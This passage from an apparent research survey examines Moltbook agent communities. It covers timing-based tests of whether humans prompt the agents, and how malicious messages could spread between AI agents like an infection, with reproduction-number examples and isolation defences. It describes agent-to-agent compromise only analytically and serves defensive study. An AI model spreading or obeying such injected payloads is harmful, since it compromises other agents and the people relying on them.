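Manik and Wang treat everything in their collection as the work of AI agents, but other researchers are less sure. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that the busiest account in its sample wrote 6,384 posts in 15 days, about one every three and a half minutes. That rate suggests automation, but the study did not verify that every account was non-human. Automation doesn't rule out human control either, since operators can shape an agent through its instructions or use a script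 to post in its name (*When Agents Talk*, 2026).

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate agents from people by their timing. OpenClaw agents check Moltbook at regular intervals, often every four hours or more, while people tend to prompt them irregularly. Each account's score is the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts, divided by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. An account with three one-hour gaps and one 13-hour gap has the same average but scores about 1.3. The paper classes scores below 0.5 as autonomous activity and scores above 1 as human prompting. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, the median was 1.08, so by this test people were prompting more than half of them.

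The timing of an agent's posts can mislead about whether a person is controlling it. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an agent may post irregularly because someone mentioned it, a request failed or its owner's laptop shut down. Regular posting doesn't prove independence either. Papadopoulos and colleagues took the synchronised timing of the seven m/askmoltys accounts as a sign that one person was running them all.

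A cautious reply on Moltbook might come from an agent that spotted a danger on its own, from an agent whose owner told it to look for dangers, or from the owner. Only the first case would show that agents warn one another without being told to.

### Why a lack of outbreaks proves little

People publish the incidents they notice and find interesting. *Agents of Chaos* does not document every failed attempt, and Microsoft Research selected a few cases to illustrate particular risks. These accounts show that such incidents can happen, but not how often. Successful warnings are especially easy to miss, because if an agent reads a warning and leaves the malicious message unopened, there may be nothing to report.

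The small number of large outbreaks could mean that agents resist infection well, or just that they seldom influence one another. Zhang and colleagues found very little back-and-forth on Moltbook, with a reciprocity of 4.1%. This is only indirect evidence of few connections, since an agent can read a payload without replying to it. With invented figures, two very different networks can give the same result:

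| | Agents exposed by each infected agent | Chance that each becomes infected | New infections per infected agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few connections, weak defences | 2 | 20% | 0.4 |
| Many connections, strong defences | 40 | 1% | 0.4 |

An infection would die out in both. But if the first network became as well connected as the second, each infected agent would infect eight others. An operator couldn't tell the two apart from a record of past outbreaks, and one who took the quiet period as proof of good defences might add those connections.

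Connections between groups can have the same effect. Suppose a company has one group of agents that reads email and another that writes code. Each infected agent infects an average of 0.5 others in its own group and 0.6 in the other group. The total is 1.1, so the infection grows, although it would die out in either group alone. Matsuoka gives a less symmetrical example with a combined figure of 1.092. Isolating the agents from outside systems and limiting what persists in their storage reduces it to 0.381. Someone who tested each group separately would have found no outbreak and might have seen no need for those controls.
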